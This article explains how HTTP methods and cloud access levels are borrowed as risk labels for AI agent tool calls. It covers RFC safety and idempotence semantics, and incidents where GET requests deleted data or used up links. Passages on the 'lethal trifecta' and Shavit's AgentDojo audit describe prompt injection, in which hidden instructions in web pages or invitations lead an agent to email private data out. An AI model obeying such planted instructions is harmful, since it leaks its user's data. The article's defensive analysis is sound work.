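# HTTP methods and cloud permission levels as risk labels for AI agent actions

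## Why would anyone use web and cloud conventions to label an AI agent's actions?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next and does it by operating other software, such as a calendar, database, payment service or cloud account. Some of these operations can cause harm, so the agent's developer needs a way to identify them before the agent acts. A risk label indicates how much caution an operation, or a single use of it, needs.

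Much of the software that agents operate already labels its operations. HTTP, the protocol of the web, gives every request a method such as GET or DELETE, and its standard sorts the methods partly by whether they are meant only to read. Cloud providers sort their permissions into classes such as read and write. Developers have begun to borrow both schemes for AI agents, though nobody designed either for that purpose. ChatGPT's custom actions, which connect the chatbot to outside services, treat GET requests as not consequential and all others as consequential unless the developer marks them otherwise, according to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*. An inherited label is a risk label that a rule copies from an existing convention, without anyone judging the action itself.

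### From a model's output to a change in the world

A language model only produces output, so to act it needs an application that runs code on its behalf. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange between the two in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names one operation and supplies its arguments. The application runs the matching code, then sends back the result. The model then either writes its answer or makes more calls. In the guide's main example, the model calls a weather tool with Paris as the location, but the same mechanism can issue a refund for a lost order.

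Suppose someone asks an agent to give a new colleague an account in the company's staff directory. The model produces a tool call, which might name the operation createUser and supply a name and an email address as arguments. The call has no effect until the application turns it into a request to the directory's API (application programming interface), the set of operations that a piece of software offers to other programs. On the web, such a request usually travels over HTTP and consists of a method, an address and often a body of data. Here it would be POST /users, with the colleague's details in the body. A request just to look up who is in the directory would be GET /users.

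Before the directory's server carries out the request, it checks for a permission, an entry in its access rules that allows this account to take this kind of action. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, a permission has a name like s3:GetObject, which covers reading a stored file. If the check succeeds, the server makes the first real change by adding a row to its database, and it may also send the colleague a welcome email. The model receives only a line of text reporting success.

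A developer who wants to offer the whole directory to an agent does not have to describe each operation by hand. Many services publish an OpenAPI document, a machine-readable description of a web API that lists each operation with its path and HTTP method. According to the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.0.1*, the format is meant to let people and computers understand a service without access to its source code. A program can turn such a document into a list of tools and each method into a risk label.

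In this format, an operation is a combination of a path and a method, and changing the parameters does not make it a different operation, as Swagger's *Paths and Operations* explains. A request to delete an empty test folder and a request to delete the customer archive can therefore be the same operation with different folder numbers, so both get the same label.

### What risk labels are for

The immediate use of a risk label is to decide when an agent should stop and ask. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk, taking into account whether it reads or writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can make the agent pause for an automatic check or hand the decision to a person. The guide's examples of actions that call for human oversight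 are cancelling a customer's order, authorising a large refund and making a payment.

The same thinking underlies the Model Context Protocol, a standard by which servers offer tools to AI agents. It has optional fields that let a server describe a tool as, for instance, read-only or destructive. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains most of these fields as ways to decide whether the agent's software should ask for confirmation before calling the tool. Confirmation prompts are the most common use of the fields today.

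Labels can also be used to train a model to decide how to handle an agent's actions. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small guard model that reviews each action an agent proposes and chooses whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. They used 7,767 of their 9,203 labelled steps for training. The full set came from five public benchmarks and from agents working in self-hosted business applications, including a ticketing system and a health records system. General-purpose models of about the same size, without this training, chose to execute more than 56% of the steps on which they should have asked the user.

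Evaluators also use labelled judgements like these to grade the agent. Under the rubric in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), an evaluator decides whether the agent ran a risky tool call without the user's permission and how severe the outcome would be.

In Chen and colleagues' data, each label applies to a single step, judged in context. The annotators knew the user's task, the steps taken so far and, for part of the data, a short profile of the user's attitude to risk, so the same action could get different labels for different users. An inherited label uses none of that information, but is still worth considering because it costs less.

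### The price of judging every operation

AWS (2026) announced in May that agents can call any of its APIs through a single tool. A label on that tool would be nearly useless, because the same tool can list files or delete them. The labels have to go on the individual operations behind it. AWS counts more than 15,000 of these and promises to support new ones within days of their launch. Labeling them all at two minutes each would take about 500 hours, and AWS would probably add new operations before the work was finished.

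Annotators who label tools from scratch disagree a lot, which is perhaps a bigger problem than the time labelling takes. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems read the names and descriptions of 6,108 tools and sort the tools into five levels of risk. All three systems chose the same level for 84.4% of the tools in one of the two collections, but for only 45.7% in the other, where the descriptions are more abstract. For 777 tools the answers were two or more levels apart, and the researchers had to review those themselves. A human expert who had not seen the results then labelled a random sample of 150 tools, choosing the same level for 60% of them and coming within one level for 77.3%. The larger disagreements were mostly about tools whose descriptions left it unclear what personal, financial or health data they could reach,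 and the expert was more cautious about those.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had similar trouble when they rated 536 tools by whether a user could undo their effects. One of them reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, kept 75 and raised 67. This is weak evidence about accuracy, as they acknowledge, because the reviewer mostly approved new ratings that an AI had proposed. It does show how much a rating depends on assumptions the rater has to make, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change or who can reverse it.

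Careful labelling can do better. Chen and colleagues report 92% human agreement on their test set. But they used two AI annotators, a list of fourteen patterns to look for and an audit of the entire test set, and they settled every disagreement themselves. They also ran only nine applications.

An inherited label, by contrast, takes almost no work to obtain. Every HTTP request has a method, and every operation in an OpenAPI document is listed under one. AWS's reference for policy writers gives each permission an access level: List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. AWS also publishes its operations and permissions as machine-readable files, which since June 2025 have included what a permission can do, such as write or list (AWS, 2025). A short script can therefore label most of the catalogue in minutes and produce the same labels each time it runs.

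Coverage is not quite complete, because some AWS operations have no permission of their own and some permissions match no operation. Consistency also has a drawback, because a rule that is wrong about a kind of action is wrong about every instance of it, whereas human annotators' mistakes are at least somewhat scattered. And the engineer who chose POST over GET was deciding how web software should handle the request, and probably wasn't considering what would happen if an agent sent it by mistake.

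### Four questions about an action

How far an inherited label can stand in for a real judgement depends on how much it reveals about four things:

1. Does the action change anything?
2. Can the change be undone?
3. How bad is a mistake?
4. Does the action disclose something or reach other people?

HTTP methods and cloud access levels come closest to answering whether an action changes anything. Adding a colleague to a directory changes it, but looking one up does not. This distinction is a sensible place to begin because an action that changes nothing leaves nothing to repair. Such an action is not necessarily harmless, though, and in Li and colleagues' rubric a tool must be read-only and have no access to sensitive data to receive the lowest risk level.

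Reversibility covers whether an action's effect can be undone, who can undo it and for how long. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can write that state back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. An audit log, for example, may hold a perfect record of a deleted entry but give the agent no way to restore it. Time matters because recycle bins get emptied and other people keep working. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased whatever a second writer had added in the meantime.

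Severity is how much harm an action does if it was a mistake. It is easy to confuse with reversibility, but deleting a scratch file may be permanent and harmless, while switching off an online shop's payment page can lose a day's sales even though it takes one click to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi keep the two separate for this reason, while Li and colleagues put irreversible actions on the same level as changes to security controls. A single scale is simpler to use, but someone who reads "high" on it cannot tell whether to make a backup first or call a manager.

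An action can also do harm without changing anything, by giving information to people who should not have it. Deleting a message does not help once someone has read it, so Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in their least recoverable class.

Disclosure is the hardest of the four to capture in a label, because it often depends on several actions together. The post on the Model Context Protocol's blog discusses the "lethal trifecta", software developer Simon Willison's name for a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. For example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a calendar invitation, and the agent follows them and emails private data out, though each step may be an ordinary operation. The post argues that the danger of a tool that searches a mailbox depends on which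 other tools the agent has in the same session. If that is right, no label on a single operation can fully capture the risk of disclosure, whether a person wrote the label or a script copied it.

### Missed risks and false alarms

A label can be wrong in two ways. A missed risk is a consequential action labelled harmless. For example, an agent tidying a photo folder might delete the only copies of someone's wedding pictures without asking, because deletion there counted as routine. A false alarm is a harmless action labelled consequential, as when an agent asks for permission to look up tomorrow's weather.

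A false alarm takes a few seconds of the user's time, but a missed risk can do almost any amount of harm. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is a mistake, *H* the harm it would then do, and *c* the harm of interrupting the user. If the user always catches the mistake, the agent should ask whenever *pH* > *c*. So if a mistake would do a thousand times as much harm as an interruption, the agent should ask when more than one such action in a thousand is a mistake. This seems to favour labelling anything doubtful as dangerous.

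But users do not always catch the mistake. If they catch it only a fraction *r* of the time, the condition becomes *rpH* > *c*, and *r* is likely to fall with every pointless prompt. Chen and colleagues warn that routine interruptions train people to approve alerts without thinking, including the ones that matter most, citing older research on alarm fatigue. Enough false alarms will therefore do some of the same damage as missed risks, because users will approve prompts without reading them.

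For this reason, a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a set of labels. Chen and colleagues report two error rates: how often a guard asks about a step needlessly, and how often it allows a step without asking when it should have asked. These correspond closely to false alarms and missed risks, although the second rate excludes actions that should have been refused outright. One model they tested, DeepSeek-V3, asked needlessly in only 3.7% of cases but failed to ask in more than 57%.

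The right balance also varies with the setting. A health records system may need confirmation before nearly every change, while a personal notepad needs hardly any. Chen and colleagues built an adjustable threshold into their guard, so a deployer can trade one kind of error for the other without retraining it. An HTTP method doesn't change with the setting, so a deployer who uses it as a risk label has to set the balance some other way.

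## What do HTTP's safe and idempotent methods promise?

Risk labels based on HTTP methods rely on definitions that engineers wrote for browsers and web servers. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) gives the current definitions. They refer to the client, the program that sends a request, and the origin server, the program responsible for the requested resource. When an AI agent makes a tool call over the web, the client is the application that runs the agent.

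A method is safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so the client neither requests nor expects any change on the origin server. A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. In the staff directory from the earlier example, GET /users is safe because it only requests a view of the entries. DELETE /users/17 isn't safe, but it is idempotent because the entry is already gone when a second request arrives. POST /users is neither, and sending it twice may create two accounts for one colleague.

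The table covers the eight methods most relevant here. A resource is whatever a web address refers to, such as a page or a directory entry.

| Method | What the client asks the server to do | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Send the current version of the resource | Yes | Yes |
| HEAD | Answer as for GET, but leave out the content | Yes | Yes |
| OPTIONS | Describe the ways of communicating with the resource | Yes | Yes |
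| TRACE | Send the request itself back, for testing | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Create the resource or replace it with the enclosed data | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Remove the resource | No | Yes |
| POST | Process the enclosed data in the resource's own way | No | No |
| PATCH | Change part of the resource | No | No |

PATCH has its own standard, and its row follows the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA)'s *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), which lists every official method. In June 2022 the registry had 39 named methods, many of them for specialised jobs such as version control. Eight were safe, 27 were idempotent but not safe, and four were neither. QUERY, a safe method that can carry a body of data, became a proposed standard in June 2026, according to RFC Editor's *RFC 10008 on The HTTP QUERY Method* (2026). The registry has columns for safety and idempotency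 but none for reversibility.

### What the client asks for and what the server does

The word "safe" describes what the client asks for, and the definition expressly allows for a server that responds to a safe request with harmful behaviour or side effects. Fielding and colleagues give two examples. Most servers add an entry to an access log after every response, and a GET request still counts as safe even if the log eventually fills the disk and the server fails. Clicking an online advertisement also sends a safe request, which often charges the advertiser's account. An agent that follows links could therefore cause charges to advertisers using only GET requests.

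The definition covers only the request because HTTP hides how a service works. The same GET request might fetch a file, query a database or run a program, and the client can't tell which. Fielding and colleagues explain that the protocol can define the form of a message, its intent and how the recipient should behave, but not what happens behind the interface. Rose (2017), writing on the HTTP working group's mailing list, similarly took an earlier version of the standard to mean that the client alone judges whether a request is safe, presumably because the client can't know what the server is doing.

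Popular summaries can make the promise of safety sound stronger than it is. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, first defines a safe method as one that doesn't alter the state of the server, then explains that servers can still keep logs or statistics. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* defines and qualifies the term similarly. A developer who remembers only the first sentence will wrongly take GET as a guarantee about consequences.

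Under the standard, the client isn't accountable for the extra behaviour, because it didn't request it. If a website lets part of an address select an action, as in "page?do=delete", the resource's owner must make sure that a safe method can't trigger that action. This is a sensible rule about fault, but a risk label has to warn that a GET request could delete a page, even if the deletion would be the owner's mistake.

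### Actions of unexpected significance

RFC 2068, the 1997 HTTP standard, reminded developers that their software represents the user on the internet. It asked them to make the user aware of actions that might have "an unexpected significance to themselves or others". The passage, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, also says that GET and HEAD should only retrieve information. This lets a browser present POST, PUT and DELETE in a special way, so that the user notices that a possibly unsafe action is coming.

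The 1999 revision, in *Method Definitions*, kept the warning about unexpected significance almost word for word. In the 2022 standard, Fielding and colleagues recommend that a program acting for a user distinguish safe from unsafe methods when it presents possible actions, so that the user can learn that an action is unsafe before the program sends the request. This is very close to a confirmation prompt, so using methods to decide when an AI agent should ask its user is less of a departure from their original purpose than it might seem.

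Fielding and colleagues describe a second use for the distinction between safe and unsafe methods that also suits agents. When a program handles content from an untrusted source, it can restrict its automatic use of unsafe methods. Neither a browser nor an agent should place an order just because a web page contains code that tries to place one.

However, one change in the wording matters more for agents than it did for browsers. In the 1997 text, the user isn't accountable for side effects because the user didn't request them. The 2022 text applies this to the client instead. When a person clicks a button in a browser, the client usually requests what the user intended, but an AI agent may not. If the model misreads an instruction and sends POST /refunds, the client has requested a refund that the user didn't ask for.

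Neither version covers this case, because both concern differences between what the client requested and what the server did. Risk labels for agents are mostly needed for a different kind of mistake, where the client requests something the user didn't want. For example, a server can follow the HTTP standard and still carry out hundreds of unwanted refunds.

### Software that depends on the promise

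Fielding and colleagues give crawlers and prefetching as the reason for separating safe methods from unsafe ones. A crawler is a program that visits pages automatically, for example to build a search index, and may request every address it finds without knowing what any of them does. Prefetching means loading a page before the user asks for it, so it appears faster. The request goes out even if the user never opens the page. Both practices would be dangerous if GET requests regularly placed orders or deleted files.

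http.dev reports that Google's crawlers also send unsafe requests, using POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE. Together with HEAD and OPTIONS, these methods make up less than 1.5% of the crawlers' requests. They come from the pages' own JavaScript, which runs while the crawler renders a page. So a program meant only to read the web can send unsafe requests that somebody else wrote.

A cache also relies on the promise when it answers a request with a stored response, because the request may then never reach the origin server. If a website owner puts a real action behind a GET address, a crawler may trigger the action unintentionally, and a cache may keep it from happening when a user requests it. Caching doesn't match safety exactly, since OPTIONS and TRACE are safe but their responses aren't cacheable. A cache may store some POST responses, although most caches support only GET and HEAD. It can't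 use a stored response to answer another POST, because POST is potentially unsafe.

Automatic retries depend on idempotence. If the connection closes before a response arrives, the client often can't determine whether the request never reached the server or the server carried it out and the response was lost. With an idempotent method, the client can send the request again in either case, because repeating it has the same intended effect as sending it once.

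Retrying a POST request might repeat its action. The standard therefore advises clients not to retry one automatically unless they know that the particular request is idempotent or can detect that the server never applied the first attempt. Some clients guess whether they can retry. A proxy, which passes requests between client and server, must not retry a POST request automatically.

An AI agent faces the same problem when a tool call times out, because the model gets an error and may well try again. Repeating a POST that issues a refund might refund the customer twice, while repeating a PUT that sets the order's status to "refunded" should have no further effect. So idempotence indicates only the risk of repeating an action.

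The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the HTTP standards, proposed a header in *The Safe Response Header Field* (1998) that would let a server mark requests, mainly POST requests, as safe to repeat. Because the mark came with the response, it could help a client decide whether to repeat a request but not whether to send it the first time. The IETF moved the proposal to "historic" status in 2021.

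Browsers also use the safe methods for security. A cookie is a small piece of data that a browser stores for a website and sends back with later requests, often to keep the user logged in. In an attack called cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as the visitor's bank. If the request carries the bank's cookie, the bank may treat it as the customer's own.

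A website can reduce the danger by marking its cookie SameSite=Lax. The browser then withholds the cookie from most requests that begin on another website, but still sends it when the request uses a safe method and opens the destination as a new page in the window. A customer who follows a link to the bank from an email therefore arrives logged in, but if a hostile page submits a POST form to the bank, the browser sends the form without the cookie. The browser is using the method to help decide whether a request carries the user's authority. The protection fails if the bank allows a GET request to transfer money, because an ordinary link could then trigger the transfer with the cookie attached.

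Automated clients such as crawlers give website owners a practical reason to keep GET requests harmless. If a public page has a link that deletes something, a crawler will sooner or later follow it. This reason is probably weaker for APIs behind a login, which crawlers rarely reach, and many of the APIs that agents use require a login.

### Safe, idempotent and reversible

Neither property concerns undoing a change, and a request that is harmless to repeat can still be harmful to make. Let *s* be the state of the server before a request, and let *f* be the change that the client asks for. Then *f*(*s*) is the state after the server has made only that change.

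- A request is safe if *f*(*s*) = *s* for every state *s*.
- It is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) for every state *s*.
- It is reversible from a state *s* if some available action *g* gives *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*.

A safe request is always idempotent and reversible too. If *f* changes nothing, doing it twice also changes nothing, and no action is needed to undo it. This is why every safe method in the table is also idempotent.

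For requests that change something, idempotence and reversibility are independent. A DELETE request that permanently erases a file is idempotent because repeating it has no further effect, but no available action can restore the file. A POST request that creates a draft message isn't idempotent, because sending it twice creates two drafts, but the user can reverse it by deleting the draft. A DELETE that moves a file to a recycle bin is both idempotent and reversible, while a POST that sends an email is neither.

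The definition of reversibility lets *g* depend on the starting state, and *g* must depend on it if *f* is an idempotent request that changes something. Idempotence means that *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*). If a single action *g* could undo *f* from every state, applying *g* to both sides would turn the left into *f*(*s*) and the right into *s*. Then *f*(*s*) = *s* for every state, so *f* would never change anything.

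So nobody can reliably undo a PUT or DELETE without knowing what was there before. If an agent sets a price to £10, it needs the old price to put it back. If an agent's DELETE moved a file to the recycle bin, restoring the file undoes it. But if a colleague had already thrown the file away, the agent's DELETE did nothing, and restoring the file would reverse the colleague's decision. The response may help the agent tell these cases apart, since in http.dev's example the first DELETE returns 200 (OK) and a repeat returns 404 (Not Found). For a PUT, the agent would usually have to read and save the old value first.

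The idempotence equation *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) also assumes that nothing else happens between the two requests. Suppose the agent sets the price to £10 and loses the connection, and a colleague then changes the price to £12. When the agent retries, the price goes back to £10. HTTP's conditional requests can prevent this because they take effect only if the resource is still in the state the client expects. Fielding and colleagues recommend them for preventing accidental overwrites, but the client has to use them, and the method name doesn't show whether it did.

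Whether *g* is available still depends on who wants to undo the change and when. The equation also leaves out anyone who has already seen the change, because *s* describes only the server.

### What the method reveals about an action

Of the four questions about an action, the method is most useful for judging whether the action changes anything. But the method only describes the requested change *f*, and the consequences depend on what the server really does. GET is reasonably strong evidence that nothing important will change, because it comes with a promise and a lot of software would break if servers often ignored it. POST is weaker evidence that something will change, because an unsafe method is only one that lacks the promise, and a server may use POST for an action that only reads.

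An HTTP method doesn't indicate whether a change can be undone. A DELETE request asks the server to disconnect an address from whatever it currently leads to. The server may or may not destroy the underlying data, and Fielding and colleagues leave that choice outside the scope of the standard. They also note that DELETE can undo an earlier PUT or POST, so the method that looks most dangerous can sometimes repair a mistake. Whether a PUT can be undone also depends on the server. One server may overwrite the only copy of a document, while another keeps the earlier versions.

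The standard's only statement about severity is that reasonable use of a safe method shouldn't cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on the server. It has no severity scale for unsafe methods. For example, a PUT request could change a colleague's nickname or her salary.

The method is an even poorer guide to disclosure. GET is the web's main way of retrieving information, and it works the same for a weather forecast and a medical record. A request can also send information out. Fielding and colleagues warn that a form that uses GET puts the user's entries in the address, which may be the wrong place for sensitive data, and suggest using POST to carry the data in the body instead. A rule that treats only GET as harmless would flag the POST request, which is more private, and allow the GET request.

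## When does a GET request change something?

Labeling GET requests harmless relies on servers to keep them read-only, which the HTTP standard cannot enforce. Some web applications delete records in response to a GET request. Even when an application follows the standard, a GET request can reveal a secret or incur charges.

### Links that delete things

In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing partly by prefetching the pages behind links. Two days later the software company 37signals warned other developers about it on its blog, Signal v. Noise, after customers of its new personal organiser, Backpack, complained that their pages were "disappearing". The post, *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), explains that the accelerator was in effect clicking every link on a page, including links such as "delete this".

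Developers had relied on confirmation boxes and logins to prevent accidental deletion, but neither stopped the accelerator. Many delete links used a script in the page to open a confirmation box, which the accelerator ignored. The login didn't help because the accelerator ran on the user's computer and had the same access as the user. An AI agent can also get past both protections. It often works with the user's own login, and if it calls the API directly, it skips any confirmation box that exists only on the web page.

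It is unclear how much damage the accelerator did. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reports that a few 37signals customers complained of deletions, and that the company blocked the program within 30 minutes of finding the cause. A programmer at another firm kept getting signed out of his email and blamed the accelerator for following the sign-out link. One reader wrote under the 37signals warning that he had lost important sales leads from a company database. But other readers tested their own sites and saw no deletions, and Google's Marissa Mayer at first told Hicks that most of the reports she had seen appeared unsubstantiated.

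Developers argued over whose fault it was. Many blamed 37signals, because the standard at the time said that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve information. In *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, David Heinemeier Hansson, one of Backpack's developers, called on Google to withdraw the program. He argued in the comments on 37signals' blog that "should not" leaves room for exceptions. Many developers had made an exception for pages behind a login, because crawlers couldn't reach them.

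In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, Willison (2005) at first agreed, citing the official definition of "SHOULD NOT", which allows exceptions for valid reasons. He changed his mind the same day, after readers pointed out that a hostile web page could use a visitor's login to trigger the same links. Programmer Ian Bicking still thought the critics focused too much on HTTP and too little on the web as it existed. Sivonen (2005) replied that such links were wrong under the standard and that Google was free to follow them.

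The critics of 37signals probably had the better argument about who was at fault. One of Heinemeier Hansson's readers recalled that ordinary crawlers had already triggered the "Revert" links on the public website of Instiki, a wiki program, so developers had been warned. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, accepted that a deletion should technically be a button. But a risk label is for predicting what a request will do, and Heinemeier Hansson's account is more useful for that. If developers felt free to break the rule behind a login, GET is a less reliable sign that a request is harmless there, and agents do much of their work behind logins.

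Sites could block the first version of Google Web Accelerator because it identified its prefetching requests in a header. When a new version appeared that autumn, Bicking complained in *Google at it again* that it had made the problems worse. Bainbridge's *Google Web Accelerator*, a post to a mailing list for WordPress developers, quotes another member's warning that the new version no longer identified itself, so the block had stopped working.

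### Links that machines open

A year before the accelerator appeared, the architecture group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, described a similar accident in *URIs, Addressability, and the use of HTTP GET and POST* (Jacobs, 2004). In its example, a mailing list confirms a new subscription as soon as the recipient opens a link in an email. If the recipient's email program prefetches the link, it subscribes the person without their knowledge. The group blamed the server and recommended a page with a confirmation button that sends a POST request.

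The reverse accident, in which software unsubscribes people who never asked, led to a separate standard. Many bulk emails carry a List-Unsubscribe header, which can contain a web address for leaving the mailing list. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (RFC 8058; Levine and Herkula, 2017) explains that anti-spam software often fetches every web address in an email's headers. *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017), from the CSA, an alliance of email senders, adds that the software does this to check for malicious content. The sender cannot mechanically tell whether a request came from the software or a person. If a GET request were enough to unsubscribe, the check would remove people from lists they wanted to stay on.

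Senders therefore made the address open a page with a confirmation step, which a person would complete but a scanner would not. This worked, but it prevented email programs from offering their own one-click unsubscribe button. It also left no way to unsubscribe abandoned mailboxes automatically, because nobody was there to confirm. People who find unsubscribing too difficult also tend to report the message as junk, which makes the sender's later emails less likely to arrive.

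RFC 8058 solves the problem by having the same address handle GET and POST requests differently. A GET request brings up the confirmation page as before, while a POST request containing a fixed phrase unsubscribes the recipient immediately. The email program must not send the POST without the user's consent. Here the HTTP method is an accurate risk label because the standard specifies what each method should do at that address.

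Still, many browsers have turned redirected POST requests into GETs, so Levine and Herkula forbid senders to redirect the unsubscribe request to another address. As a GET, the request would only fetch a page, and the recipient would stay on the list.

An agent that opens every link in an inbox to see what is there behaves much like an email scanner. It can open an RFC 8058 unsubscribe address without unsubscribing anyone, as long as it uses GET and doesn't press the confirmation button. RFC 8058 doesn't cover the other links in the email, so a GET request to one of them might change something.

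### Addresses that carry data out

A GET request can do harm even if it changes nothing on the server. Whoever runs the server can record the requested address, including any information in it. Jacobs gives the example of a bank that puts the customer's account number in the address of the account page. If the customer follows a link from that page to an advertiser's website, the number may end up in the advertiser's logs, because browsers can send a site the address of the page a visitor came from.

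An agent adds a further danger because it may choose the address itself after reading text that an attacker wrote. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes an audit in which a language model reads the user's request and plans which tools the task should need. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against that plan. Shavit tested the audit on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the content an agent reads.

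The audit raised many false alarms, and a large share of them concerned harmless lookups. Shavit therefore sorted the benchmark's 69 tools by hand, working from their descriptions, to see which ones the audit could skip:

- 44 were local reads, which look at the user's own email, calendar, files, chat, travel or banking data and have no outward effect.
- 24 were writes or outward actions.
- One, get_webpage, was an external read. It fetches a page from the web, and the address it requests can carry data out.

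Exempting the local reads cut the share of legitimate calls that the audit flagged from 25.0% to 13.9%, while the share of attacks that got a harmful step past the audit stayed at 2.0%. When Shavit also exempted get_webpage, false alarms fell to 8.6%, but successful attacks rose to 5.8%. Fetching a web page is normally a GET request, so a rule based on HTTP methods would have exempted it along with the local reads, and that one wrong label out of 69 would have nearly tripled the number of successful attacks.

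The absolute rates probably don't apply to current agents. Shavit replayed recorded runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and in a small live trial a newer model resisted all 20 attacks without any defence. The sorting also relies on a single reading of the descriptions, and Shavit acknowledges that the audit would miss a leak through any tool wrongly classed as a local read. But the reason for setting get_webpage apart holds for any model. The tool supplies two parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, so an agent that can also read private data needs no other tool to leak it.

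The response to a GET request can also reach the wrong person. Web Accelerator kept copies of pages on Google's servers, and Google confirmed to Hicks that the tool had shown people pages bearing other users' names on as many as five sites. Mayer blamed how those sites had set their caching instructions and stressed that the viewers were not logged in as the people named.

### Reads that use something up

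A queue is a list of messages through which one program hands work to others. In a warehouse, for example, each message might be an order to pack. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, a program collects the next message in a queue by sending a GET request. According to Microsoft's *Get Messages*, this hides the message from every other program for 30 seconds, or for up to seven days if the request specifies a longer time. The program that collected the message is expected to do the work and then delete it.

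An agent that makes this request only to check what is waiting could therefore delay an order. The delay is usually temporary, because the message reappears when the time runs out. But Azure also counts how often programs have collected each message, and that count doesn't go back down. A program that uses this count to set messages aside after several failed attempts would treat the agent's check as a failed attempt. The request isn't idempotent in practice either, because repeating it immediately will usually return a different message.

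Microsoft's *Peek Messages* describes a harmless alternative in Azure that uses the same method and path but adds the parameter "peekonly=true". It returns the message without hiding it or raising the count. In an OpenAPI document, the two requests would be one operation with one label, so distinguishing them would require labeling individual tool calls.

A GET request can use up a one-time link. Supabase, a service that handles logins for other applications, can email a new user a link to confirm their account. Supabase's *auth email templates* warns that email security software may open the link first and use it up, so that the user sees the error "Token has expired or is invalid". It suggests using a code to type in or a page with a button instead. In the forum thread *"Link protect" software breaks passwordless auth*, customers of Auth0, another login service, report that some people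 asked for several more links, lost each one the same way and then found their accounts blocked. An agent that opens a login link to check where it leads could cause the same problems.

A GET request can also erase the record of which topics a user hasn't read. The blog post *google web accelerator and the dangers of prefetching* points out that most bulletin boards record when a user last viewed a topic. A program that opened every link would mark all the topics as read, and the user could no longer see which were new.

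Some data services charge for each lookup, so an agent that looks up 10,000 companies at five pence each would spend £500 using only GET requests. A large number of requests can also burden a server, even if nobody pays per request. One commenter on the 37signals warning argued that prefetching could multiply the load on a website that followed every HTTP rule.

### Effects that someone would mind

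Almost every request leaves some trace, such as an entry in an access log, so a label for every request that has an effect would be useless. The W3C group tried to separate the effects that matter from the rest. It considered a visitor counter safe because visitors don't commit to anything by raising the number. Jacobs advises developers to use POST if a request resembles an order, changes something in a way "that the user would perceive", or makes the user accountable for the result.

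People disagreed even about the counter. In an email that Jacobs (2003) forwarded to the group's public mailing list, Noah Mendelsohn of IBM wrote that he considered such a request unsafe.

Asking whether the user would notice the change works well for deleted pages and cancelled subscriptions, but less well for an agent's other mistakes. Nobody notices when an account number ends up in a stranger's log, and in the warehouse the person affected is a customer waiting for a parcel, not the user. A risk label needs a broader test, such as whether the user or anyone else affected would object if they knew about the effect. Log entries and ordinary counters would pass this test because people who run websites expect them, but a leaked account number or a wasted login link would fail.

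How much a change matters can depend on the person. Losing the unread marks on a hobby forum is usually trivial, but it matters to someone who uses unread messages as a to-do list.

### What the API description shows

Google tried to guess which links were harmless. In another post to the WordPress list, *Google Web Accelerator*, Deaton (2005) quotes what seems to be the company's explanation that the program skipped encrypted pages and any address with a question mark in it. The question mark rule had some basis in the HTTP standard of the time, which, as Connolly (2004) pointed out, noted that some applications had traditionally used such addresses for operations with significant side effects.

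But the rule evidently failed to protect 37signals' customers, and Mayer conceded that the assumption behind it might be wrong. The rule would also cause many false alarms today, because APIs routinely put search terms and filters after a question mark. In Azure's case it would flag the wrong request, because a GET request to the plain address hides the message, while one to the address ending in "?peekonly=true" leaves it unchanged.

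A labeller with an API description can do better by looking at the names, parameters and explanatory text of each GET operation.

| Clue in the description | What it suggests | What a labeller could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "delete", "revert", "confirm" or "logout" in the name or path | The request performs an action | Actions with neutral names, such as Get Messages |
| A parameter that accepts a whole web address | The caller can send data to a server of its choice | Private data in an ordinary search term |
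| A parameter such as "peekonly" or "visibilitytimeout" | Ordinary reading hides the item or uses it up | Services that consume items and offer no alternative |
| Phrases such as "can be used once" or "marks as read" in the text | The read changes what happens next | Anything the developer didn't write down |

A script can check the first three clues with a list of words, although it will flag some harmless operations, such as one that lists deleted files. The last clue requires someone, or a language model, to read the text. For example, the remarks near the end of Microsoft's page for Get Messages explain that other programs can't see a collected message. A script that reads only the method and the name would miss this. Prices are even harder to detect, because providers often publish them on a separate page.

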